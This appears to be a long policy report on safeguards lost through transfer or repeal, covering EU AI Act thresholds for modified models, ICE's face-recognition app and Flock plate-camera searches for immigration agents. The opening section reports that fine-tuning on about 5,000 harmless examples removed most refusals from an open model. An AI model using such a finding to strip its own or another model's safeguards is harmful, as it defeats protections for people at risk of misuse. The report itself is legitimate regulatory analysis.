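The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The guidelines use computation as an indication of such a change, and treat the modifier as a provider if the modification takes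 more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³.

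By comparison, a single pass through 5,000 training examples of 200 tokens each covers a million tokens. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 5,000 harmless examples were enough to remove most of the same model's refusals.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold (one third) | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fallback threshold, if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure | about 700 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
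| 5,000 examples | 1 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The threshold is five million times the computation in the last row. On a single chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second, the fine-tuning would take two minutes and reaching the threshold would take 19 years. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, a modifier reaches the threshold only by using a third as much training data as the original developer, which almost nobody who fine-tunes a model does.

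The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify under the rule. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since developers may later use much more computation to modify models. It also argues, reasonably, that not every modification should make someone a provider. Hugging Face has hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models, many made by students and hobbyists, and requiring legal filings for all of them would produce a great deal of paperwork that few people would read.

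A lower percentage would not change much. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), published before the guidelines, proposed counting fine-tuning toward the Act's computation thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, and argued that this would spare individuals, small organizations and research centers. For Llama-3.1-8B, 15% would still mean more than 2 trillion tokens. Computation is a reasonable guide to how much a model might have learned, but removing refusals takes very little of it.

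The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. If someone used little compute to remove the safeguards from one of the most advanced models, the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk and made that person a provider. This case does not appear in the guidelines' discussion of modifiers. The guidelines' reasoning also suggests that smaller modifications remain partly the original developer's concern. The stated reason for the threshold is that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should consider smaller ones when it assesses its own model.

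That reasoning covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Someone who becomes the provider of such a model by modifying it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Training Llama-3.1-8B took far fewer operations. Anyone who modified it enough to become a provider would have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties don't include testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

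Providers who release such a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation duty. The Commission does not count a license as open-source if it requires large companies to get separate permission, as the Llama 4 license does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions that protect public safety or fundamental rights, so a developer can ban some dangerous uses without losing the exemption.

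### A new ban and the military exclusion

The 2026 amendments also added a ban that applies to people who tamper with safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that providers may not market a system for this purpose. They also may not market one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material unless they have taken reasonable precautions, such as filters or refusal training. Those precautions must address attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". A provider is therefore less likely to be at fault if someone retrains an open model to remove its refusals.

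Anyone who uses the retrained model to make such images is still breaking the law, regardless of the model's license or how little computation the retraining took. But the authorities have to find that person, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer.

None of this helps with a case like ChatBIT. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems marketed or used, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a European army fine-tuned an open model to analyze intelligence, the Act would not require it to test the result or follow the original use policy. The exclusion exists mainly because EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so any limits have to come from national law, international law or the army's own rules.

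The Act's military exclusion refers only to AI systems, while its exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore keeps its duties as a provider even if some of its customers are armies. A system that serves both military and civilian purposes also remains under the Act, and police work counts as civilian.

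## A border face-recognition app used on streets and by local police

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration officers use to identify people by their faces. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs border crossings, developed the app and had it running in May 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, got access on May 20. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). By September, ICE's privacy office had approved a similar app for local police.

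CBP kept its matching system and let other agencies send it photos, rather than handing out copies as the developer of an open model does. It therefore has a record of every search. Even so, the app was used on the streets with fewer safeguards than CBP's face matching had at airports. Some of those safeguards worked only at a border crossing, and DHS withdrew others across the department in February 2025, three months before ICE got the app.

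### How the app identifies someone

An officer photographs a person's face, and the app sends the photo to CBP. Software there converts the face into a list of numbers and scores how closely it resembles those in stored photos. The software returns photos that score above a chosen threshold as possible matches, along with names and other personal details. Because the scores measure only resemblance, a possible match may be a different person.

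DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, ICE's entry in the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses, lists the technology company NEC as CBP's supplier. The app can also read identity documents and take fingerprints through the phone's camera. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that officers take fingerprints if the face search finds nothing. A result can include a person's date of birth, possible citizenship, family relationships and whether they may have overstayed a visa.

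The app combines records that agencies used to search separately. Its user manuals mention data from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much larger total for the government databases behind the app, but a single scan may not search all of them.

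### Why a street is harder than a checkpoint

CBP built its face-matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, because Congress ordered it to keep biometric records of people entering and leaving the country. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) describes several years of testing and pilots before the system went into operation. At an airport, a traveler with a passport stands in front of a fixed camera, usually in good light. CBP can compare the photo with photos of the passengers it expects on the flight. If the match fails, an officer looks at the passport.

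On a street, the person may be turning away, wearing a hat or sitting in a dark car. They may have no document with them, and the officer has no passenger list. The software therefore has to search a far larger set of photos, which gives it more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f* each time it compares them. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* other people is

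1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

If *f* is one in a billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 3 in 10 million with 300 passengers and about 22% with 250 million photos. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the software will then miss more people who are in the database, especially when the photo is poor. The formula is only a rough guide, because relatives tend to look alike and so real comparisons are not fully independent. It also doesn't account for people on the street who have no photo in the database, for whom any match is wrong.

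The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other civil liberties groups noted in a letter that CBP does not treat a match as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem (EPIC, 2025). But ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE thus put more trust in a match than the agency that built the app did, even though a match deserved less trust in the setting where ICE used it.

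### The rules DHS withdrew

In September 2023, DHS issued a directive on face recognition that covered every agency in the department. It prohibited using the technology for indiscriminate tracking or to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* adds that new uses had to be reviewed and approved, and that a match could not be the sole basis for civil enforcement. Deportation is a civil matter in US law, so the rule would have applied directly to ICE.

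DHS removed the directive from its website between February 14 and 19, 2025, according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the department. About a week later, DHS marked its 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps as archived. That policy had allowed apps to collect personal information only when a DHS mission directly required it, and had required officials to document the reason.

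EPIC treats both documents as repealed, which is a reasonable inference from how officers have behaved since, but removing a page does not necessarily cancel a directive. Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups demand DHS shut down ICE’s Mobile Fortify app* reports that the groups asked DHS to clarify whether the directive still applied. Without an answer, a person scanned by an officer cannot point to a rule that DHS admits is in force.

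WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS had approved the app after dismantling centralized privacy reviews and removing its limits on face recognition, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The order of events is uncertain, because the project dates the app's initial privacy review to February 1, 2025, when the directive was still online. Either way, the directive was gone from the website by the time officers started using the app.

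Outsiders may also find it harder to see future reviews. 404 Media obtained the Mobile Fortify review through a public records request. In March 2026, WIRED reported that DHS had ordered staff to label such reviews as drafts, which would exempt them from disclosure. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts*, the department reportedly removed several CBP officials who had questioned whether the orders were legal.

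### What ICE had in place when it started

US agencies must carry out a privacy impact assessment when they introduce a new system that collects personal data. DHS officials first fill in a shorter form, the privacy threshold analysis, to decide what further review a system needs. The privacy officers of CBP and ICE concluded that Mobile Fortify was "privacy sensitive" and required both an impact assessment and a public notice describing the records. ICE published no new assessment and relied on a 2019 assessment for its enforcement database. Biometric Update reads that assessment as covering biometrics only for people ICE already knew about.

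According to the same form, people cannot decline a scan and get no notice when an officer takes their photo or fingerprints. At ports of entry, US citizens could opt out of face matching and show a document instead, and CBP limited how long it kept photos, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

Photos from Mobile Fortify stay in CBP's Automated Targeting System for 15 years, even if they match nobody or show a US citizen. CBP built that system to assess travelers and cargo, and EPIC notes that 15 years is the system's usual storage period. That period may make sense for a record of a border crossing, but it also applies to the app's photos of people who were only walking down a street.

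CBP reported in the AI inventory that it had monitoring protocols for the app, while ICE reported that it was still developing its own. ICE also listed testing, an impact assessment, independent review and an appeals process as in progress, although its officers had been using the app for months. ICE had not tested the matching models itself, since CBP owned them.

CBP's monitoring is only a partial substitute. CBP can see that an officer submitted a photo and what the software returned, but it would need ICE's records to learn whether the officer then handcuffed the wrong person. An appeals process therefore matters too, because the person handcuffed is often the first to know that the match is wrong.

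A Trump administration memo required agencies to stop using high-impact AI by April 2026 if it lacked certain minimum safeguards. According to FedScoop, ICE had not yet completed several of them. ICE and CBP were still using the app in June. This complied with the memo only if ICE had completed the remaining safeguards or obtained an exemption.

### Scans, errors and protesters

Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that DHS had used face recognition in the field more than 100,000 times. WIRED gave the same figure for Mobile Fortify in February, possibly from the same source. If the figure is right, officers averaged over 400 scans a day after ICE got the app. The figure counts scans, and officers may have scanned some people more than once.

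DHS has published no error rate for these scans. If one result in a thousand were wrong, 100,000 scans would produce about 100 errors, but the real rate could be much higher or lower. The evidence of mistakes comes from individual cases. In testimony obtained by 404 Media, a CBP official said the app returned two different, incorrect names when officers scanned a woman they had detained in an immigration raid. EPIC's letter cites another case, in which a biometric match led ICE to wrongly determine that a US citizen could be deported.

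The first case is especially hard to reconcile with ICE's position that a result is definitive, because a second photo of the same woman produced a different name. An officer who scanned her only once would not have seen the discrepancy.

Officers have also scanned people who were watching or protesting against them. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged this at a congressional hearing in June 2026, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). He said the department had identified people at protests in New Jersey who had also been at protests in Oregon. The 2023 directive would have prohibited scanning people solely because they were protesting, though it would not have prohibited every scan of a protester, since protesters sometimes break the law.

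Nicole Cleland, a plaintiff in EPIC's lawsuit, was following immigration officers by car in Minnesota in January 2026. She alleges that a Border Patrol agent called her by name, told her he had face recognition and threatened her with arrest. Three days later, DHS revoked her membership in Global Entry, a program that speeds up airport checks for travelers considered low-risk. DHS gave no reason in its notice. The timing is suspicious, though it does not prove that the scan led to the decision. According to EPIC's complaint, it could have, because CBP continuously vets members using the Automated Targeting System.

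### Face scanning by deputized local police

The 287(g) program, named after a section of immigration law, lets ICE authorize local officers to do some of its work. Officers in the program's Task Force Model can make immigration arrests during ordinary patrols. NPR reports around 1,300 agencies in the Task Force Model. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* counts more than 1,300 agreements with about 1,100 agencies across the whole program. Some of these agencies also search license plate cameras for ICE.

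The plan to let local officers scan faces became public in June 2026, when *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) described an internal privacy review of an app called the ICE Task Force Module. The review dates from September 2025 and lists September 24 as the launch date, so local officers may have been using the app for months by then. CBP also released an app for deputized officers, Mobile Identify, in November 2025. Biometric Update believes the Task Force Module is Mobile Fortify, while NPR found it unclear whether the two use the same technology.

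The local app compares a face with more than 250 million visa and travel records. The officer then sees an instruction either not to detain the person for ICE or to contact ICE with a reference code. This reveals much less than Mobile Fortify, which shows the officer a name, citizenship and family details. Withholding these details guards against a deputy using the app to look up a neighbor. But without a name or photo, the officer cannot notice that a match looks wrong and has to rely on ICE to catch the mistake.

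Most of the other protections are no stronger than ICE's own. People receive no notice, and CBP stores each photo and the location where it was taken for 15 years. ICE's privacy office recognized that officers would not know people's citizenship before scanning them and might photograph US citizens, but it still approved the app for three years based on existing assessments.

Clare Garvie, a researcher at New York University's Policing Project, told NPR that it was unclear whether officers need a reason to stop someone before scanning them. It is also unclear how ICE trains local officers, who audits their searches or how someone could challenge a mistake. These gaps matter more in the local program because a federal agency can retrain its own officers after an error, but would have to work through more than a thousand chiefs and sheriffs to retrain local police.

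### The department's defense and the lawsuits

DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology to support law enforcement "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". Its privacy officers say existing assessments and notices cover the apps. For the version for local police, they cite the assessments of CBP's face-matching system, the Automated Targeting System and ICE's enforcement database.

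This argument has some force, because a new phone app does not always create a new privacy problem, and the system that does the matching went through years of review. The privacy officers also did not contradict themselves by saying that the apps require an impact assessment and concluding that an older one is enough. The 2012 public notice for the Automated Targeting System allows DHS to use the system's data to help enforce any law the department administers, including immigration law.

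An impact assessment is supposed to examine who will be affected and how. The older assessments mainly concern travelers, cargo and people already in ICE's files, so they could not have examined what happens when a small-town deputy scans a passenger during a traffic stop. Using an assessment of airport cameras to cover that scan formally meets the requirement but leaves most of those questions unanswered.

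Several lawsuits challenge the scanning. Illinois and Chicago argue that DHS dropped the limits on its border tools when it took them into cities. Their case also challenges the wider deployment of Border Patrol agents in Illinois, so the court could decide it on other issues. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, the government moved to dismiss the case in March 2026, and Judge Sara Ellis scheduled a ruling on that motion for July 30. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* describes a separate case in Maine, where observers allege that agents used phones to identify them.

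EPIC and three observers sued in July 2026 under the First Amendment and laws including the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise First Amendment rights, except records within the scope of authorized law enforcement. Much of the case will probably depend on that exception. ICE told a member of Congress in April that it collects information to identify people its officers engage with, even if they are not arrested, and that some protest activity might obstruct its operations. EPIC responds that watching officers from a safe distance is not obstruction.

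In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to restrict or ban face recognition by ICE and CBP. A statute would be harder to remove than the 2023 directive, which DHS could withdraw without a vote or a public announcement.

### Transfer and repeal

The table separates what changed because the tool moved from what DHS removed at the source.

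| Safeguard | CBP at ports of entry | CBP and ICE on streets | Local officers | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Applied until February 2025 | Absent from the website before ICE got access | Same | Repeal |
| Central privacy review | Part of the department's process | Reportedly dismantled before approval | ICE's own privacy office approved the app | Repeal |
| Privacy impact assessment | Covered the border system | ICE relied on an older assessment | ICE relied on older assessments | Transfer, and ICE's decision not to write a new one |
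| Monitoring | CBP's responsibility | CBP reported protocols in place; ICE was developing its own | Not public | Transfer |
| Chance to decline | US citizens could opt out | None | No notice of the scan | Transfer |
| Limits on photo storage | CBP limited storage | 15 years | 15 years | Transfer |

If DHS had kept the directive, it would still have applied when the app moved from CBP to ICE, because it covered the whole department. ICE could not have detained someone based on a match alone. The directive would probably have covered deputized officers too, since they work under ICE's direction and search a DHS system. It would not have given people on the street a chance to decline, or shortened how long CBP keeps their photos.

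The two causes also made each other worse. Losing the rule against relying only on a match would have mattered less at an airport, where an officer normally has a passport to check. But ICE officers started using the app on the street after the rule was gone, and there may be no other evidence there of who someone is.

Keeping the directive might not have been enough. No independent body enforced it, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog that might have investigated a breach, had lost most of its members. But the woman for whom the app returned two wrong names, or her lawyer, would still have had a written rule to cite.

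## License plate cameras searched by outside agencies

Local police also search license plate camera data for immigration agents, without transferring any equipment. The police department that pays for the cameras still owns the data, but officers in other towns and states can search it through a network run by the company Flock Safety. In August 2026 Flock had over 120,000 cameras in 49 states and contracts with more than 6,000 municipalities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*.

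Several states restrict what police may do with plate data. These laws applied mostly to the departments that owned the cameras, while officers searching from elsewhere were subject to other laws. Flock has since blocked some kinds of access. Blocks based on who is searching seem to have worked better than filters based on the reason an officer gives for the search.

### How the network works

A Flock camera photographs every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plate and notes the make, color and details such as a roof rack or a broken window, and Flock stores the results in a central database. An officer can look up where a car has been, search for vehicles that match a description or ask for an alert the next time a car passes a camera. Police rarely get a warrant for this.

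Each customer has its own network of cameras and can keep the data to itself or share it with named agencies, agencies within a certain radius, agencies statewide or agencies nationwide. Agencies that turn on the nationwide setting, National Lookup, can search the camera data of others that have done the same. A department that wants to follow a suspect across state lines therefore has a reason to share its own data with the other participating agencies.

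*ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (Koebler, 2025) reported that a single search by Dallas police for "ICE+ERO" in March 2025 reached 6,674 networks with 77,771 devices. ERO is the part of ICE that handles deportations.

Officers have to enter a reason for each search. Flock logs the reason along with the agency, the time and the number of networks searched. A department can download a "network audit" of all outside searches of its cameras, but the audit doesn't show what a search found.

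### Three routes into Washington State's data

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) asked 48 agencies in Washington State for their audits and sharing settings, and received records from 35. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) compares the audits with the settings and describes three ways federal agencies reached local data.

| Route | How it worked | Washington agencies affected |
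|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing ("front door") | The department's settings gave Border Patrol access by name | At least 8 |
| Access without explicit approval ("back door") | Border Patrol searched the cameras although it was not on the department's sharing list | At least 10 |
| Searches on another agency's behalf ("side door") | A local officer with access ran the search for a federal agency | A limited number of searches by Washington police, and thousands with immigration-related reasons by police elsewhere |

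The unapproved searches ran from at least May 9 to August 24, 2025. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) gives the same dates for a trial of its product by CBP, Border Patrol's parent agency. Flock also reports that it removed federal agencies from the statewide and national lookups that August. The ten departments had therefore probably turned on National Lookup, and Flock had probably let Border Patrol use it like any other police force. UWCHR could not confirm this, because the records did not show which departments had turned on National Lookup.

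If that explanation is right, the departments agreed to share data with police nationwide but may not have realized that this included Border Patrol. Some did not know they had agreed to share nationwide at all. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) describes a suburban Chicago police chief who did not know his department had opted in.

A department could not tell from its own sharing list who had access. UWCHR found three agencies with no documented federal or immigration-related searches, and suggests this may be because all three had a policy of sharing only within Washington. Its appendix does not fit this explanation well. One of the three, the Kittitas County sheriff, listed organizations outside the state, including the Postal Inspection Service. Police in Renton and Prosser listed no organizations outside the state, yet Border Patrol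 searched both departments' networks. Renton's list of networks shared with it had 91 entries, but its officers' searches reached as many as 6,511 networks.

Officers can run searches on another agency's behalf without any special setting. In May 2025, someone at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. UWCHR considers this almost certainly a violation of the Keep Washington Working Act, which restricts local help with civil immigration enforcement, although a criminal case can't be ruled out from that one word. UWCHR also cites a local blog's report that federal agents emailed police mailing lists to ask for searches, and that officers from several departments did so.

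In Florida, ICE requests for license plate camera searches are legal and routine. A state trooper told the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) that ICE agents sometimes call him before an operation. If they can show him a warrant for an arrest or deportation, he looks up when the person usually drives through an area.

### Counting searches by the reason given

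The first large body of evidence came from Danville, a small city in Illinois. Researchers who wished to stay anonymous obtained its network audit through a public records request and gave it to Koebler's outlet, 404 Media. The audit covered June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025 and contained millions of searches. The researchers found more than 4,000 with immigration-related words in the reason field.

Police searched Danville's cameras as part of nationwide searches. Each one leaves an entry in the log of every network it reaches, so one city's log can show what police are doing across the country. For the same reason, adding up the counts from different cities would count many searches several times.

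The keyword method wrongly counts some searches as immigration enforcement and misses others. Many entries mentioned Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the division of ICE that also investigates drug and human trafficking. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said they had helped HSI find a member of a retail theft ring. The Missouri State Highway Patrol had entered "immigration" for a traffic stop that its spokesperson said involved signs of human trafficking. The method also misses any immigration search for which the officer typed only "investigation". The 4,000 searches are good evidence that police regularly searched the network on behalf of immigration agents, but they do not show how often.

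Vague reasons are also a problem in New York. An August 2026 report by the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) and the civil rights organization LatinoJustice PRLDEF documents searches that police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga explicitly ran for ICE, some with the reason "Immigration (civil/administrative)". The groups also infer from search patterns at the State Police, the state's intelligence center and the Lancaster police that further immigration searches may have been logged under generic labels. Both groups campaign for tighter rules.

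A new state law has banned formal and informal cooperation with ICE since August 25, the day the report came out, so the searches in the report do not show that anyone broke the ban. A new office under the state attorney general will enforce the law. S.T.O.P. points out that the office can act only on searches it can see, and that an officer who wants to help ICE quietly can leave the word out.

### Why state bans did not follow the data

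On May 9, 2025, a user at a sheriff's office in Texas searched for a woman and entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search reached cameras in Prosser, Washington. Abortion is legal in Washington, and the state has laws to protect people who seek one, but those laws do not govern an officer in Texas. UWCHR cites later reporting that the Texas authorities had considered charging the woman.

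Illinois had tried to prevent this with a 2023 law that prohibits plate reader operators in the state from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. Before sharing with an out-of-state agency, departments must get a written declaration that it won't use the data for these purposes. Adams (2025) reports in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that the law sets no specific penalties, and that 14 Illinois departments with public sharing lists were sharing with 551 agencies outside the state. Even a police chief who had collected all the declarations would have depended on the reason field to learn whether agencies were complying with them.

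Danville shows how easily a police department can misjudge how its cameras are being used. Its police chief told Koebler that his officers did not use plate data to enforce immigration law, and the mayor said that "what is being alleged is not happening". Both may have been right about Danville's own officers, but the log recorded how other agencies had used Danville's cameras.

After the Texas search became public, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias had his office audit Flock's data sharing with a sample of 12 local agencies. In August 2025 he announced that the audit had found that CBP had access to Illinois cameras, and ordered Flock to shut it off. His announcement, published by the Citizen Newspaper Group as *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, does not give the number of agencies affected, so it can't be used to estimate how common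 the problem was. A follow-up found that police in Forest Park had been sharing data with CBP.

Flock disputed that it had broken the law, and it may be right. The Illinois ban depends on the purpose of a search, and one person interviewed by the Illinois Times pointed out that CBP may have been investigating human trafficking. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, accepted part of the blame, writing in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that Flock had given the public inaccurate information and "didn't create distinct permissions and protocols" for federal users.

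California's simpler law forbids police from sharing plate data with any agency outside the state, whatever the purpose. Software can enforce most of that rule because Flock knows where each agency is, even though it cannot know why an officer is searching.

### San Francisco's 299 searches

San Francisco broke the California rule before Flock turned off National Lookup for the state in March 2025. Out-of-state agencies searched the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation cited by Mission Local (2026). At least 19 of those searches mentioned ICE, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

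In May 2026, a routine police audit found another 299 improper searches made over about a year. The outside agencies no longer had direct access to San Francisco's cameras, but the city had allowed the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among police forces, to search them. That center had given nighttime access to analysts at the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento. The analysts ran searches for federal and out-of-state agencies, reportedly unaware that California law prohibited this.

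The agencies included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US Marshals and the state police of Idaho and Oregon. Their stated reasons ranged from homicide and kidnapping to theft and poaching. Police found no request from ICE or its parent department. The IRS and other federal agencies share information with ICE, so the data could still have reached ICE later, but there is no evidence that this happened. According to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026), San Francisco's police chief, Derrick Lew, could not establish what the outside agencies had learned because the audit did not show which searches had produced a match.

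Police put the 299 searches at 0.005% of the total, which implies about 6 million searches of the city's cameras in a year. The 299 include only searches that the audit identified as improper, and it might have missed some where an analyst left out the name of the requesting agency. Still, a fall from 1.6 million to a few hundred suggests that turning off National Lookup stopped most of the direct sharing.

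KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that a Flock spokesperson said the logs had let the police find the problem and that "this is how accountability is designed to work". Once the police found it, Lew immediately cut off the intelligence center. But each of these searches also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, and the San Francisco police say their department was the first to notice.

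### What Flock changed and whether it worked

Flock has added many restrictions since 2025, most of them after a new law or a damaging news report. The table lists the main ones up to January 2026 and the gaps each left.

| Date | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | National Lookup off for California agencies | A search by a California user for someone outside |
| June to August 2025 | Filters that block immigration or abortion searches in states that restrict them | The same search with a vaguer reason |
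| July 2025 | Out-of-state sharing ended in Virginia, and a case number required | A search by a Virginia officer for someone else |
| August 2025 | Federal trials ended; federal agencies removed from state and national lookups | Direct sharing where a department agrees to it; searches by local police for federal agents |
| December 2025 | An offense category required for every search | The officer still picks the category |
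| January 2026 | One switch to turn off all sharing with federal agencies | Searches by local police for federal agents |

The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission provides a test of these changes. Its officers normally deal with boating and endangered species, but Governor Ron DeSantis had enrolled nearly 800 of them in the 287(g) program, under which ICE also lets local police scan faces. In January 2026 they ran 38 searches listing "immigration" as the reason, each across more than 5,000 networks. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* found the searches in the audit of Ball State University in Indiana. Police in several other states had run immigration searches on the same cameras that month.

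These officers gave an honest reason for their searches, and a filter would have caught it, but Flock applies the filters automatically only where state law restricts such searches. Other agencies have been able to turn them on since November 2025, and thousands apparently had not. Some of those departments probably approve of helping ICE, and others may never have looked at the setting. The option to block federal agencies did not stop these searches, because state police ran them.

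Where the filters do apply, a researcher told GovTech, an officer can get around them by entering a broader term such as "investigation". The offense category required since December should make that a little harder, because an officer now has to pick a false category rather than a vague word. But Flock also began hiding sensitive fields in network audits to protect officers and open investigations. 404 Media reports that entries have become vaguer and that authorities have advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to repeat the Danville study.

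Cameras can also help ICE without anyone running a search. Flock's system compares passing plates with lists of wanted vehicles that the FBI distributes. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that only ICE adds plates to one of these lists, "Immigration Violator", and that some of the plates are linked to warrants no judge has reviewed. A department that subscribes to the list gets an alert when a listed car drives by. ICE does not receive the alert, but the department can call ICE or stop the car. Police in Sparks, Nevada, used this list while their public page named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use of the cameras.

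Langley announced further changes in August 2026, after The Washington Post found about 50 cases of officers misusing the cameras, often to follow wives or former girlfriends. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better...* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) lists the main changes. By January 1, every police customer must use a tool that locks out officers with abnormal search patterns until their department reviews them. Officers must tie each search to a case in their records system, except in emergencies. Camera owners can also choose which offenses outside agencies may search for.

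These measures should help against an officer who searches out of jealousy, because his own chief wants to catch him. In Savannah, Georgia, the police fired six employees that same week over misuse that an earlier, voluntary version of the audit tool had revealed. The measures will probably do less about searches run for ICE when the department approves of them. Such searches can have genuine case numbers, and an officer who runs them every day may not look abnormal. The searcher's own department also reviews any alert, rather than the department whose cameras were searched.

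### Who controls the data

Flock's standard answer to critics is that customers own their data and decide who may search it. In its reply to UWCHR, *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety maintained that it never shares data without a customer's "knowledge or permission". On this view, towns can switch off immigration searches if they object to them, and are entitled to help ICE if they want to and state law allows it. This division of responsibility is reasonable for a company with customers in both Florida and California.

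Customers need accurate information to exercise this control, and in 2025 many did not have it. Two months before its reply to UWCHR, Flock had admitted it lacked separate permissions for federal users. Customers also often failed to use the information they had. When UWCHR asked for the audits, several records officers did not seem to know how to get them, and the city of Sedro-Woolley said it had never run one.

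The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reports that Flock's default agreement in Massachusetts also lets the company itself share data for "investigative purposes," even when a department restricts the data to its own officers. The clause does not show that Flock has done so.

Flock has begun taking on federal law enforcement customers again, though it says it has no contract with ICE or other agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Langley (2026) explains in *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* that local departments are hidden from federal agencies by default. A department must first make itself visible, then the federal agency must request access and the department must accept. This is much clearer than the 2025 arrangement, when one checkbox seems to have been enough.

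Police argue that they need a wide network because criminals cross boundaries and American policing is unusually fragmented. Langley counts roughly 18,000 agencies, many very small. He cites the search for the Brown University shooting suspect, which took several days and required agencies to work together quickly. Flock says its cameras have helped find more than 2,000 missing people. San Francisco's police defended the cameras even while announcing the improper searches, crediting them with contributing to a "historic drop" in crime during staff shortages.

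Individual cases show that the cameras can be very useful, but their effect on overall crime is less certain. UWCHR notes that Flock's own analysis is more favorable than some outside studies. A kidnapping case also does not justify every use of the network. The August changes are meant to let the department share data for kidnappings and refuse it for civil immigration cases, but this works only if officers at other agencies report their purpose honestly.

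Deleting data sooner limits searches without relying on anyone's honesty. Once Flock deletes a record, an officer in Texas cannot search for it under any law or for any reason, although agencies can keep the results of earlier searches. Flock is cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence in a case. In September 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police to delete records within 30 days unless they belong to an active investigation. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes a Wyoming bill that would allow only three minutes for plates that match no investigation or violation. Under that rule, cameras could still spot a stolen car as it passed, but they could not help a detective who learns of a murder the next morning find out which cars were nearby.

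## Spyware sold to governments under conditions

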